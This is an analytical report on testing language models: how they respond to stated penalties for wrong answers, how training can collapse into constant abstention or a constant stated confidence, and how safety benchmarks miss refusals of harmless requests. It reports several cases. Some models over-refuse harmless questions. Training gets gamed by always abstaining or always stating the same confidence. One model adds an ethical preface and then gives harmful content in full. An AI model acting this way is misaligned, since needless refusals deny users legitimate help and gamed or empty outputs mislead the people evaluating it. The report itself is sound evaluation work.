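Experiments on larger models have given mixed results on how much a stated penalty for wrong answers affects their behavior. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces RiskEval, a test that states a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The paper tests ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. On Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard academic questions, how often the models abstained hardly changed as the penalty rose, although at 100 points a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

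After the models had answered, Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to their stated confidence. Every model's score rose, and the researchers conclude that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it. The support for this is weaker than it sounds, because all ten models still averaged below zero at penalties of 10 or more, and a model that always abstained would score zero. They scored this low because they were often confident and wrong. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero, but it stated the lowest confidence, about 51% on average, so the threshold probably blocked nearly all of its answers, which would bring any model close to zero.

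Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, similarly found that 11 leading models did not respond to stated penalties when answering mathematics, medical and graduate-level science questions. With penalties from 1 to 100 points, the models typically abstained on under 1% of questions and got over 10% wrong.

Moon describes two studies in which models responded partially to a stated penalty or confidence threshold. Wu, Tam and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models declined more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, but still did not follow the best policy. The models did better when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. Kumaran and colleagues reported in 2026 that large models abstained more as the confidence threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when it needed to be only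 10% sure.

It isn't clear why models responded in some studies and barely responded in others. Models may say "I don't know" more readily to questions about obscure facts than to mathematics problems, but Wu, Tam and colleagues also saw a response on multiple-choice questions. Newer models have since overtaken all the models in these studies, so the leading models of late 2026 may respond differently.

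### Changing the prompt to get a better response

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a model's decisions about whether to answer or abstain through the prompt alone. They asked the model to state its confidence, told it the points for each outcome and gave it five principles, including making no assumptions without evidence. A correct answer usually earned 1 point, an error lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4, so answering had the higher expected score only when the chance of being correct was above 70%. After each abstention, they made the model guess to find out what answer it had withheld. Their main measure was the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of correct answers withheld, so always answering and always abstaining both scored zero.

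The researchers report that their prompt improved this measure by 28.7%, compared with answering the same number of questions, chosen in order of stated confidence. That figure is the average percentage change for three models on PopQA, and most of it comes from Llama 3 8B, whose score rose from 0.275 to 0.490. GPT-5 mini's score fell from 0.482 to 0.444.

All three models would have scored higher under the points stated in their prompts by abstaining on every question, which would earn 0.40 per question. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong, so it would have earned about 0.34 per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have earned about 0.37 and Llama 3 8B about 0.21.

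Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. A model that followed the stated points would respond strongly to both. Raising the penalty from 1 point to 100 lifts the threshold from 70% to over 99%, so the model should stop answering almost entirely. Its weak response to the penalty suggests that GPT-5 mini reacted to the offer of a reward without working out how sure it needed to be. When the prompt no longer asked the model to state its confidence, coverage fell from 56% to 25%, even though the stated points were the same.

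### Training with a penalty for errors

Training can change behavior that prompting doesn't. Standard reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, so it teaches models to guess. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, its abstention rate quickly fell to zero. TruthRL rewards correct answers too, but it also deducts a point for each error.

Mohamadi and colleagues used the same scheme with penalties of different sizes. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, for each penalty and tested the copies on 2,538 mathematics problems.

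| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| L = 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| L = 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

Training with a one-point penalty reduced errors by about five per 100 problems and correct answers by only one. Raising the penalty to ten points removed another 3.5 errors but also 25 correct answers. The one-point version is therefore the better of the two unless an error does more than about seven times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

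They also trained a smaller model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Penalties of one to five points cut its errors from about 15% to under 2%. It abstained on roughly 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so it had learned something about which puzzles it was likely to get wrong.

Training gives each of these models a fixed level of caution that doesn't adjust to a penalty stated in the prompt, so a user with a different penalty needs a different model. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on a range of penalties and stated the penalty in each prompt. This model grew only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it didn't match the separate models.

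### When training ends in constant abstention

With a penalty of 20 points, the logic-puzzle model ended up abstaining on every puzzle. With a penalty of 10 points, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles partway through training, but later on only 10%.

Gao and colleagues trace this kind of collapse to the training method, which has the model answer each question several times and rewards each response relative to the others in the group. Most groups that mixed abstentions with other responses contained no correct answers. If seven of eight responses are wrong and the other is "I don't know", the abstention is the best in the group, so training makes abstaining more likely, however small the penalty for an error. If the model eventually abstains on every attempt, all its responses earn the same reward and it stops learning.

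When Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with TruthRL's rewards, it abstained on 83% of the Natural Questions test and answered 12% correctly. With prompting alone, it had answered 23% correctly. Under the penalty for wrong answers used in training, the trained version still scored higher, at 7 points per 100 questions. The prompted version scored −22 because it got 45% wrong. To avoid such heavy abstention, Gao and colleagues' own method, KARL, first trains partly on accuracy alone, so that the model learns to use what it knows before it learns when to abstain.

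Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analyse the collapse mathematically in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Their theorem applies to a model whose average reward is below zero when training begins, so it does worse than if it always abstained. Such a model can raise its reward by answering every question less often, without learning which ones it gets right. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but Che and colleagues show that this penalty allows collapse more readily than the penalty on weight changes that theorists sometimes analyse instead.

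Many models would start in this position at L = 3, including the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' paper and Moon's 12 checkpoints. Developers can at least anticipate the risk, because they already record the average reward in every training run.

Training a model to abstain on one kind of question can also make it abstain on another. R-Tuning trains a model to say "I don't know" on training questions where it seemed unsure. After Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on Natural Questions, it abstained on 88% of a set of multiple-choice science questions. With prompting alone, it had answered 82% of them correctly.

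### Training models to state confidence or follow a threshold

Another approach rewards a model for stating accurate probabilities, so that the same model can be used whatever the penalty for errors. Mohamadi and colleagues compared a model trained this way with their own mathematics models, which were trained with a penalty for errors. The two approaches did equally well when scoring didn't penalize errors, but training with a penalty gave better scores when it did, especially when the penalty was high.

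Training for confidence can also produce a trivial policy. Moon tried it three times on OLMo 3 7B, and in two of the runs the model gave 29% as its confidence for about 99% of its answers. Its Brier score improved because its stated confidence had previously been near 100% almost every time, but a nearly constant number couldn't help a user decide which answers to trust. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, where applying a 75% threshold to the model's stated confidence yielded about 7 points per 100 questions.

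Moon also trained OLMo 3 to decide for itself whether to answer, using about 2,300 trivia questions with the threshold in the prompt. One version was trained with thresholds of 50% and 90%, and another with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The table shows the share of test questions each version answered, with an external threshold for comparison.

| | t = 30% | t = 50% | t = 60% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
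| Trained on two thresholds | 17% | 31% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Trained on four thresholds | 64% | 27% | 19% | 5% | 0% |
| External threshold | 68% | 36% | 27% | 10% | 1% |

The version trained on two thresholds answered fewer questions at 30% than at 50%, when it should have answered more. It had learned roughly how often to answer at the two thresholds it had seen, but not what a threshold means. The other version answered less as the threshold rose and almost never reversed a decision. It scored better than always abstaining would have at 40% and 60%, which it hadn't seen in training, but not at 75%.

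When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question at a threshold of 75%, both versions lost their caution and answered about 93% of the questions. When the prompt instead stated the penalty for an error as points lost, they answered between 32% and 43%, and no fewer when the penalty was four points than when it was one. These results come from one training recipe, mostly on one small model, so they don't rule out training a model to follow a threshold. Qwen2.5-7B, when trained on two thresholds, did score better at 75% than it would have by always abstaining.

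### Running the test

To test whether a model responds to the penalty for wrong answers, an evaluator can ask the same questions at several stated penalties, such as 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. Coverage should fall as the penalty rises, and the score at each penalty should be at least zero, which is what a model would score by always abstaining. System A shows why both checks are necessary. Sorted from most to least confident, its 1,000 answers fall into batches of 300, 300, 300 and 100, which are right 95%, 80%, 65% and 30% of the time. The table gives its total points under four policies.

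| | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stated price | 750 | 540 | 300 | 150 |
| Always gives its 900 most confident answers | 720 | 540 | 180 | −900 |
| Answers as many as the first policy, chosen at random | 750 | 450 | 0 | −450 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first policy gives 1,000, 900, 600 and 300 answers as the penalty rises. The second policy gives the same 900 answers at L = 1 and gets the same score, so testing only at that penalty can't distinguish a fixed habit from a response to the penalty. Random abstention passes the coverage check at every penalty but loses 450 points at L = 9. Constant abstention never answers more as t rises and never scores below zero, so the evaluator should also check whether the model scores above zero at some penalties. A score near zero at a high penalty isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that is rarely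 90% sure of anything should answer very little at L = 9.

The evaluator should repeat the test with the penalty for a wrong answer worded in several ways, including as points lost and as a required level of confidence, and should add an unrelated instruction, such as a request for brevity. One run should state no penalty, because most people won't state one when they ask questions.

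## Counting refusals of harmless requests in safety scores

Many safety tests contain only requests that a system should refuse, such as requests for help with fraud, malware or violence. The score is usually the share of these that the system refuses or answers without giving harmful help, so a system that refused every message would score 100%.

To detect safety scores inflated by refusals, an evaluator also has to count refusals of harmless requests. Almost every current model will explain how to make soup, so a few hundred requests this ordinary may produce no refusals. Researchers therefore write harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

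### How the tests are built

The first dedicated test of this kind was XSTest (2023), which contains 250 safe requests that researchers wrote by hand in ten categories. One category uses words with a second, violent meaning, as when a programmer asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) describe this history in *RefusalBench*, a biology benchmark unrelated to the one of the same name by Muhamed and colleagues. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 automatically generated requests. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests refusals in biology, reports that among 32 models tested on OR-Bench, those that blocked more toxic requests also rejected more harmless ones.

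Current models have almost solved XSTest. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), Jordan ran six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, through ten public test sets in August 2026. The table shows the range of refusal rates on four sets of harmless requests, counting only refusals that the models wrote themselves.

| Test | Requests | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
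|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| OKTest | 300 | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2% | 45.2% |

The models each refused between one and seven requests on XSTest, so a developer who reports a low XSTest refusal rate in late 2026 has shown very little about how its model compares with others. FalseReject, a 2025 test covering 44 categories of sensitive topics, still separates the models well.

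The builders of newer tests look for requests that models get wrong, so the higher refusal rates on these tests don't mean that users meet refusals that often. For *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) wrote harmless questions from Wikipedia articles, tried them on three small models and used the results to steer the next batch. They then favoured questions on which a larger group of models disagreed. This selection makes the test efficient for comparing models, but estimating how often models refuse in ordinary conversations requires a sample of real requests.

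Some tests pair each harmless request with a harmful one on the same subject. For example, someone writing a leaflet for pensioners might ask how bank scams work, while someone else might ask for a message to use in such a scam. A model that reacts only to words like "scam" will refuse both or neither, so it gets exactly one of the two right. JailbreakBench includes harmless requests that mirror its harmful ones, and FORTRESS pairs hostile requests with harmless counterparts on subjects including weapons and political violence.

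Close pairs also make the labels harder to agree on. *The Safety Operator* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 200 pairs in which the harmless request shares sensitive keywords with its harmful counterpart. The paper acknowledges that some of the "harmless" requests are borderline or dual-use (the answer could serve both good and bad purposes). Over-refusal rates on these pairs were about 18–20%. If a careful reader would refuse some of the same requests, the test is counting some good judgement as over-refusal.

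Human checks reduce this problem. Deniz and colleagues had two people label 200 of their harmless questions, and both agreed with the benchmark's labels on 99.0% of them, compared with 93.5% for harmful requests. Agreement on the harmless questions was probably so high partly because they came from encyclopedia articles, which rarely lead to questions that anyone would call dangerous. Other researchers clean up existing tests before using them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses 962 OR-Bench requests that its researchers filtered by hand.

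### Refusals that the model didn't write

A request to a commercial system often passes through a filter, a separate program that can stop it before the model answers. In Jordan's tests, Anthropic's filter stopped 794 of the 7,664 requests sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 790. An evaluator who read only the model's replies would have missed about half of the refusals.

Opus 5 itself refused 6.2% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, the lowest rate of the six models. The filter blocked another 17.4%, and counting both brings the total to 23.6% and moves Opus 5 from first place to fourth. On harmful requests, leaving out the filter would make Opus 5 look worse, because the model refused 59.7% of the requests in HarmBench and the filter blocked another 34.6%. Both kinds of refusal matter to someone who wants to know what happens when they use the service.

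Counting refusals by their opening words is also unreliable. Over Jordan's full set, a search for standard refusal phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while two language model judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often began with a refusal and then answered. The same search undercounted Opus 5's refusals, at 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%, because the model declined more conversationally.

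### Combining the two kinds of error

An evaluator can combine the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in several ways. The balanced average is the mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered. Youden's J is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. Peirce used the same subtraction to score Finley's tornado forecasts. A system that refuses every request scores 50 on the balanced average and 0 on J, and so does one that answers every request. The two measures always rank systems in the same order because the balanced average equals 50 + 50 × J.

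Neither measure depends on how common harmful requests are, and they are rare in ordinary use. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. System G refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 95 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones, or about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one. System H is stricter and refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 20% of the harmless ones.

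An evaluator can score a model with a weighted sum, adding 1 point for each harmless request it refuses and *w* points for each harmful request it answers. A lower total is better.

| | System G | System H | Refuses everything | Answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95 | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Harmless requests refused | 4,995 | 19,980 | 99,900 | 0 |
| Balanced average | 95 | 89.5 | 50 | 50 |
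| Youden's J | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost, *w* = 10 | 5,045 | 19,990 | 99,900 | 1,000 |
| Cost, *w* = 1,000 | 9,995 | 20,980 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Cost, *w* = 10,000 | 54,995 | 29,980 | 99,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Cost, *w* = 100,000 | 504,995 | 119,980 | 99,900 | 10,000,000 |

Each of the four policies is best under one of these weightings. If answering a harmful request is ten times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the system shouldn't refuse anything. If it is 100,000 times as bad, the system should refuse everything, which in practice means nobody should offer the service.

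J also weighs harmful answers against needless refusals, though an evaluator may not notice this. It gives equal weight to one percentage point of the harmful requests and one point of the harmless ones. Here those are 1 request and 999 requests, so J treats one harmful answer as being as bad as 999 needless refusals. If one request in ten were harmful, it would treat one harmful answer as being as bad as 9 needless refusals. J is still a good default when nobody knows how often harmful requests occur, but the weighted sum of the two error rates is better for a company that can estimate this from its own traffic.

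Some researchers use an F1 score instead. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) counts refusing a harmful request as a success and combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of refusals that were correct. The test mixes 500 ordinary requests with all the harmful ones in StrongREJECT (313 in Jordan's copy). Refusing every request would score 56% on that mixture, and 86% with only 100 ordinary requests. System G would score about 4% on its 100,000 requests. An F1 score therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the mixture and the score for refusing everything.

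### How the rankings change

Jordan's results can show how counting refusals of harmless requests affects a ranking. The table uses StrongREJECT for harmful requests and FalseReject for harmless ones. For Opus 5, it includes the requests its filter stopped. It omits GPT-5.6 Sol because Jordan doesn't say how many of the 146 requests that model's filter stopped came from each test.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Youden's J |
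|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.8% | 45.2% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 36.7% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 27.1% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.1% | 28.7% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.9% | 15.2% | 0.80 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 comes first on harmful requests and last on J, while Gemini 3 Flash comes last on harmful requests and first on J. The first column separates the models by only three percentage points, or about nine requests, so the order there is partly luck. The second column separates them by 30 points, a difference that a buyer who looked only at the first column would miss. However, the harmless requests in this set are unusually hard, and all five values of J would be higher on ordinary ones.

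Deniz and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger group of 24 models. The rank correlation between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones was 0.84, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. The paper uses shorter names for several of the small models. The balanced averages below are calculated from their scores.

| | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered | Balanced average |
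|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.3% | 67.8% | 83.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.9% | 92.8% | 94.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.2% | 96.8% | 95.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.4% | 99.6% | 95.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.5% | 100.0% | 77.8 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku ranks second of the 24 models on safety score but 21st on balanced average. Its successor, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored about 6 points lower on harmful requests and 29 points higher on harmless ones. Gemini 3 Flash has the opposite fault to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It answered every harmless question but gave unsafe answers to nearly half of the harmful requests.

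Deniz and colleagues conclude that current training can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones because they share too many surface features. The correlation supports this as a description of most of the models they tested. It doesn't show that a developer has to choose between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and Gemma 3 4B did well on both sets. This small model has the highest balanced average partly because the test measures whether a model engages with a harmless question, not how good the answer is.

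Some published safety scores include harmless requests but give them little weight. HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford, averages XSTest, which includes harmless requests, with four other tests. If the five tests count equally, a model could gain 10 points on each of the three tests of harmful requests, lose 25 on XSTest and still have a higher average. Among the ten models that Deniz and colleagues could compare, those with higher XSTest scores tended to do worse on new harmful requests. They recommend reporting the scores separately, because an average can hide a gain on one kind of request and a loss on the other.

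The choice of safety measure changed the headline result of *SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026), which presents a method for merging several specialised versions of a model into one. The paper's overall score averages five abilities, including safety, which it measured using only harmful requests. On this score, SLIM ranked first of 11 methods on Llama-3.1-8B. An appendix adds 940 harmless requests, of which SLIM's merged model refused 16.3%, more than any other method's. Replacing the safety part with a balanced average over harmful and harmless requests moved SLIM to second, behind a method whose model refused 3.3% of the harmless ones. On Gemma-2-9B, SLIM stayed fourth.

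Over-refusal is only part of the reason for that change. The balanced average halves every difference in harmful refusals, so SLIM would have lost its lead even if both methods had refused the same number of harmless requests. J avoids this halving, but SLIM still comes out about one point behind. The researchers deserve credit for running a check that could only hurt their result.

### Refusals in biology research

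Weidener and colleagues compared refusals in computer-aided protein design, where both kinds of error can be serious. Their 141 requests form 47 groups of three that differ only in the biological material, which is a harmless human protein, a borderline case or a dual-use one. Official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins determine each request's category. The researchers gave each request to 19 models five times in May 2026, and three language models judged the replies.

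Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The researchers also wrote 15 requests with an openly harmful aim and no legitimate purpose, which every model should refuse. The table shows seven of the models. The first J compares harmless requests with dual-use ones, and the second compares harmless requests with the openly harmful ones.

| | All refused | Harmless refused | Dual-use refused | Openly harmful refused | J, dual-use | J, openly harmful |
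|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
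| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Kimi K2.6 refused more requests than any other model, but its refusals gave almost no indication of which requests were risky. Grok 4.20 separated harmless from dual-use requests best, though it ranked only seventh by refusals. Claude Opus 4.5 refused about a third of harmless requests, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused over three quarters. Both versions refused every dual-use request, so the additional refusals brought no benefit that this test could measure. Weidener and colleagues attribute these rates to Anthropic's whole service, including its filters, and not to the models alone.

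The first J counts every refusal of a dual-use request as correct, which is hard to defend because these requests kept an ordinary research purpose. Some people who study dangerous organisms do so to develop treatments. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that no expert judged whether the borderline and dual-use requests should have been refused. If most of the dual-use requests should have been answered, Claude Opus 4.5's 100% refusal rate would be a fault and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 17% would be close to right.

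The second J avoids this problem, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from eighth place to second. But it depends on only 15 requests, which are also much easier to recognise as harmful. The researchers detected refusals of these 15 by searching for standard phrases, so they may have missed less direct ones. This could partly explain the odd finding that GPT-5.4 Mini refused dual-use requests four times as often as openly harmful ones. Grok 4.20 comes first on both measures, but Gemini's position depends on how the reader settles the dispute.

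### Partial help

Many replies fall somewhere between a refusal and a full answer. Suppose a company's security manager asks for a fake phishing email to use in staff training. The system could decline, offer a guide to spotting phishing instead, describe what such an email contains without writing it, or write it in full. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) separates these cases on a four-level scale: no help, an alternative, partial help and full help.

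Other researchers have to decide how to count replies that fall between answering and refusing. The judging instructions in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) count a reply that answers only part of the request as a non-refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses OR-Bench's categories and includes replies labeled "indirect refusal" in the refusal rate. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades refusal severity from 1 to 5, with partial refusals at 2 and replies that shut down the whole conversation or scold the user at 5.

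Counting partial answers as refusals can change a model's over-refusal rate more than switching models does. *OPIUM* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's internal activity so that it refuses harmful requests without refusing too many harmless ones. In a test on 318 harmless requests from FalseReject, Qwen2.5-7B with this adjustment answered 61% in full and another 33% partially but safely. Its over-refusal rate is therefore 39% if partial answers count as refusals and 6% if they don't. For Llama-3.1-8B the two rates are 59% and 46%, because most of its failures were complete refusals. The gap between the models is 20 points under the stricter count and 40 under the other, so the stricter count understates the difference a user would notice.

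The same ambiguity can hide harm when requests are dangerous. In the biology test, nine of 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests but gave partial help on at least a tenth of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of these requests and gave partial help on 64%, so counting partial help as refusal would raise its refusal rate to 81%. Weidener and colleagues didn't assess what the partial replies contained. Some may have withheld everything dangerous, and others may have given all of it with a warning. Deniz and colleagues read replies from Gemma 3 27B and found that it would add an ethical preface and then supply the harmful content in full.

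OpenAI changed its training in 2025 to encourage useful partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, which describes part of the training of GPT-5, explains that earlier models were trained either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. This works badly for dual-use questions, where the intent is unclear and a general answer may be safe even if a detailed one isn't. In the newer training method, graders instead score each reply for helpfulness and for safety, and the reward is the two scores multiplied together.

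Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1 and are multiplied to give the reward. A detailed but dangerous reply might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A flat refusal scores 1 for safety but might score only 0.1 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.1. A safe general explanation that scores 0.6 for helpfulness gets 0.6. A model that always refuses therefore gets a low reward, even though over-refusals aren't counted separately. OpenAI reported that the method made models more helpful, improved safety, especially on dual-use requests, and made the remaining failures less severe.

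The results still depend on the graders. If they overrate vague advice, the model can learn to give safe but uninformative replies, which users will find harder to recognise than refusals. Someone could also ask for a dangerous procedure in small pieces that each look safe. An evaluator comparing models trained this way should score every reply for both safety and helpfulness, because a refusal rate would not reflect most of what the training changed.

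### Refusals that count as a pass

Some tests reward refusals even though they aren't meant to measure refusal. Bias audits usually score the wording of a model's replies, and a polite "I can't assist with that" contains no biased wording. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the results. They asked three small models questions about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, such as how the model would feel about renting a room to one of them. In a second set of questions, they also asked what should be done in practical matters such as housing assistance.

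Only Llama 3.1 8B refused any questions. In the first set, it refused 43 of 60 questions about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In the second, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. Auditors often delete refusals before scoring, which hides this difference. Kashif and colleagues kept the refusals in and applied seven common bias measures, including word lists and language model judges.

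None of the seven measures detected the unequal refusals, and several made the model look fairer. One word list found 2.16 times as much biased language in replies about North Koreans as in replies about Americans when refusals were excluded, and 1.95 times as much when they were included. For one of the judges, including refusals lowered the ratio from 4.96 to 3.78. The model refused requests about North Koreans more often, yet counting refusals made its treatment of them look better. The ratio rose on another word list, HurtLex, but only because the program split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on the list.

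These measures score one reply at a time, but a single refusal can't show that a model refuses one group more than another. Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting refusal rates for each group alongside the bias in the completed answers, with a third category for replies that begin with a disclaimer and then answer. Refusals can also be miscounted. The original search missed twenty of Llama's refusals because they used a curly apostrophe in "can't". Before the researchers fixed this, the second set appeared to contain 71 refusals instead of 91, and the ratio between the groups appeared to be 1.15 instead of 1.76.

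All the refusals come from one small, old model, so the gap may be larger or smaller in other models, though the flaw in the measures doesn't depend on the model.

A single scoring rule can also determine whether a refusal counts as a failure or a pass. *MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026) tests whether agents misuse stored information, for example by revealing one user's details to another. By default, an agent that refuses to act fails the task. Under the alternative "safety-aware" scoring, a refusal passes in two of the five categories, because leaking nothing is the safe outcome there. An agent that refused all 120 tasks would score 0% under the default rule and 40% under the alternative. Jiang and colleagues publish both versions, so readers can see how much of a score comes from refusing.

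### When over-refusal may be worth it

A developer can reasonably accept many needless refusals if the harm is severe enough. Someone whose harmless question goes unanswered can usually rephrase it or look elsewhere, but nobody can undo a mass poisoning. In the example of 100,000 requests, the stricter System H refuses 14,985 more harmless requests than System G and stops four more harmful ones, which is about 3,750 needless refusals for each additional harmful request stopped. That trade might be worth making to prevent help with a weapon that could kill thousands, but it would be absurd to make it to prevent a rude joke.

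The argument depends on whether a refusal prevents the harm, and often it won't. People with bad intentions can rephrase a request, search the web or use a different system. In the biology test, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of 75 attempts at the openly harmful requests. If one refusal in ten prevents the harm, the evaluator should divide *w* by ten. A harm that seemed 10,000 times as bad as a needless refusal then counts as only 1,000 times as bad, and System G is the better choice again. Weidener and colleagues add that refusing more harmless requests doesn't make a model harder to trick.

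Needless refusals can also do more harm than a simple count of them would show. One refusal can stop an agent's whole task. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of refusal, the agent will finish only about 60% of the time. Needless refusals also mainly affect people who work with sensitive subjects, including many of those trying to prevent the same harm the refusals are meant to prevent.

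Severe harm is therefore a better argument for strict refusals in a narrow field than for caution everywhere. Suppose all 100 harmful requests and 500 of the harmless ones concern one dangerous subject. A system that refused everything on that subject and answered everything else would stop every harmful request and block only five harmless ones for each. Its J over all 100,000 requests would be 0.995, far better than System G's. Its J within the subject would be zero, because it would refuse every researcher as well as every attacker. A company might still decide that this is right for a few subjects, and give verified researchers another way to get answers. It would need a test with harmless requests from the same field to see the effect on legitimate users, since the overall score would look almost perfect.

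## Auditing a published reliability claim

Suppose a developer announces that its new chatbot produces "half as many hallucinations" as the old one. On a test of 100 questions, the old model answered everything and got 40 wrong. The claim would be true if the new model gave 20 wrong answers, whether it answered more questions correctly or declined to answer some of them.

| | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
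|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Successor that knows more | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Successor that answers less | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The newer model, which abstains more often, may not have learned anything, because the old model would do just as well, on average, if it abstained on a random half of the questions. A reader who has all three counts can see this immediately. Most announcements omit at least one count, but readers can often work out what is missing.

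### The procedure

1. Recover the shares of questions that the system answered correctly, answered wrongly and left unanswered.
2. Recompute the error rate over all questions, over answered questions and over responses that weren't correct.
3. Find the penalty at which the ranking flips. This is the difference in correct answers divided by the difference in wrong ones. For the quieter successor and the old model it is 30 ÷ 20, so the successor is better only if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. If one system has more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, there is no such penalty.
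4. Compare the result with always abstaining and with abstaining at random.
5. Look for the things that the counts can't show, which are forced-answer accuracy, refusals of harmless requests and the grading rule.

Two published figures are usually enough for the first step. Every figure in this table is written as a fraction of 1, so a net score of 54 becomes 0.54.

| Published figures | Correct | Wrong |
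|---|---|---|
| Accuracy *a* and net score *n* | *a* | *a* − *n* |
| Accuracy *a* and hallucination rate *h* | *a* | *h* × (1 − *a*) |
| Coverage *c* and selective accuracy *s* | *c* × *s* | *c* × (1 − *s*) |
| Net score *n* and hallucination rate *h* | (*n* + *h*) ÷ (1 + *h*) | *h* × (1 − *n*) ÷ (1 + *h*) |

The remainder is unanswered, or partially correct if the test has that grade.

A claim of higher accuracy should be checked the same way, since a model can raise its accuracy by guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench could score "I don't know" lower (3 or 4 out of 10) than a fair answer containing hallucinations (5 or 6).

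### GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini

In September 2025 OpenAI published all three shares for two of its models on SimpleQA, so the first step is done. The last three rows are calculated from those shares.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong ÷ answered | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong ÷ not correct | 33% | 99% |
| Points per 100 questions at L = 1 | −4 | −51 |

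A marketing department could truthfully say that the newer model's error rate is 65% lower across all questions, or 29% lower across the questions it answers.

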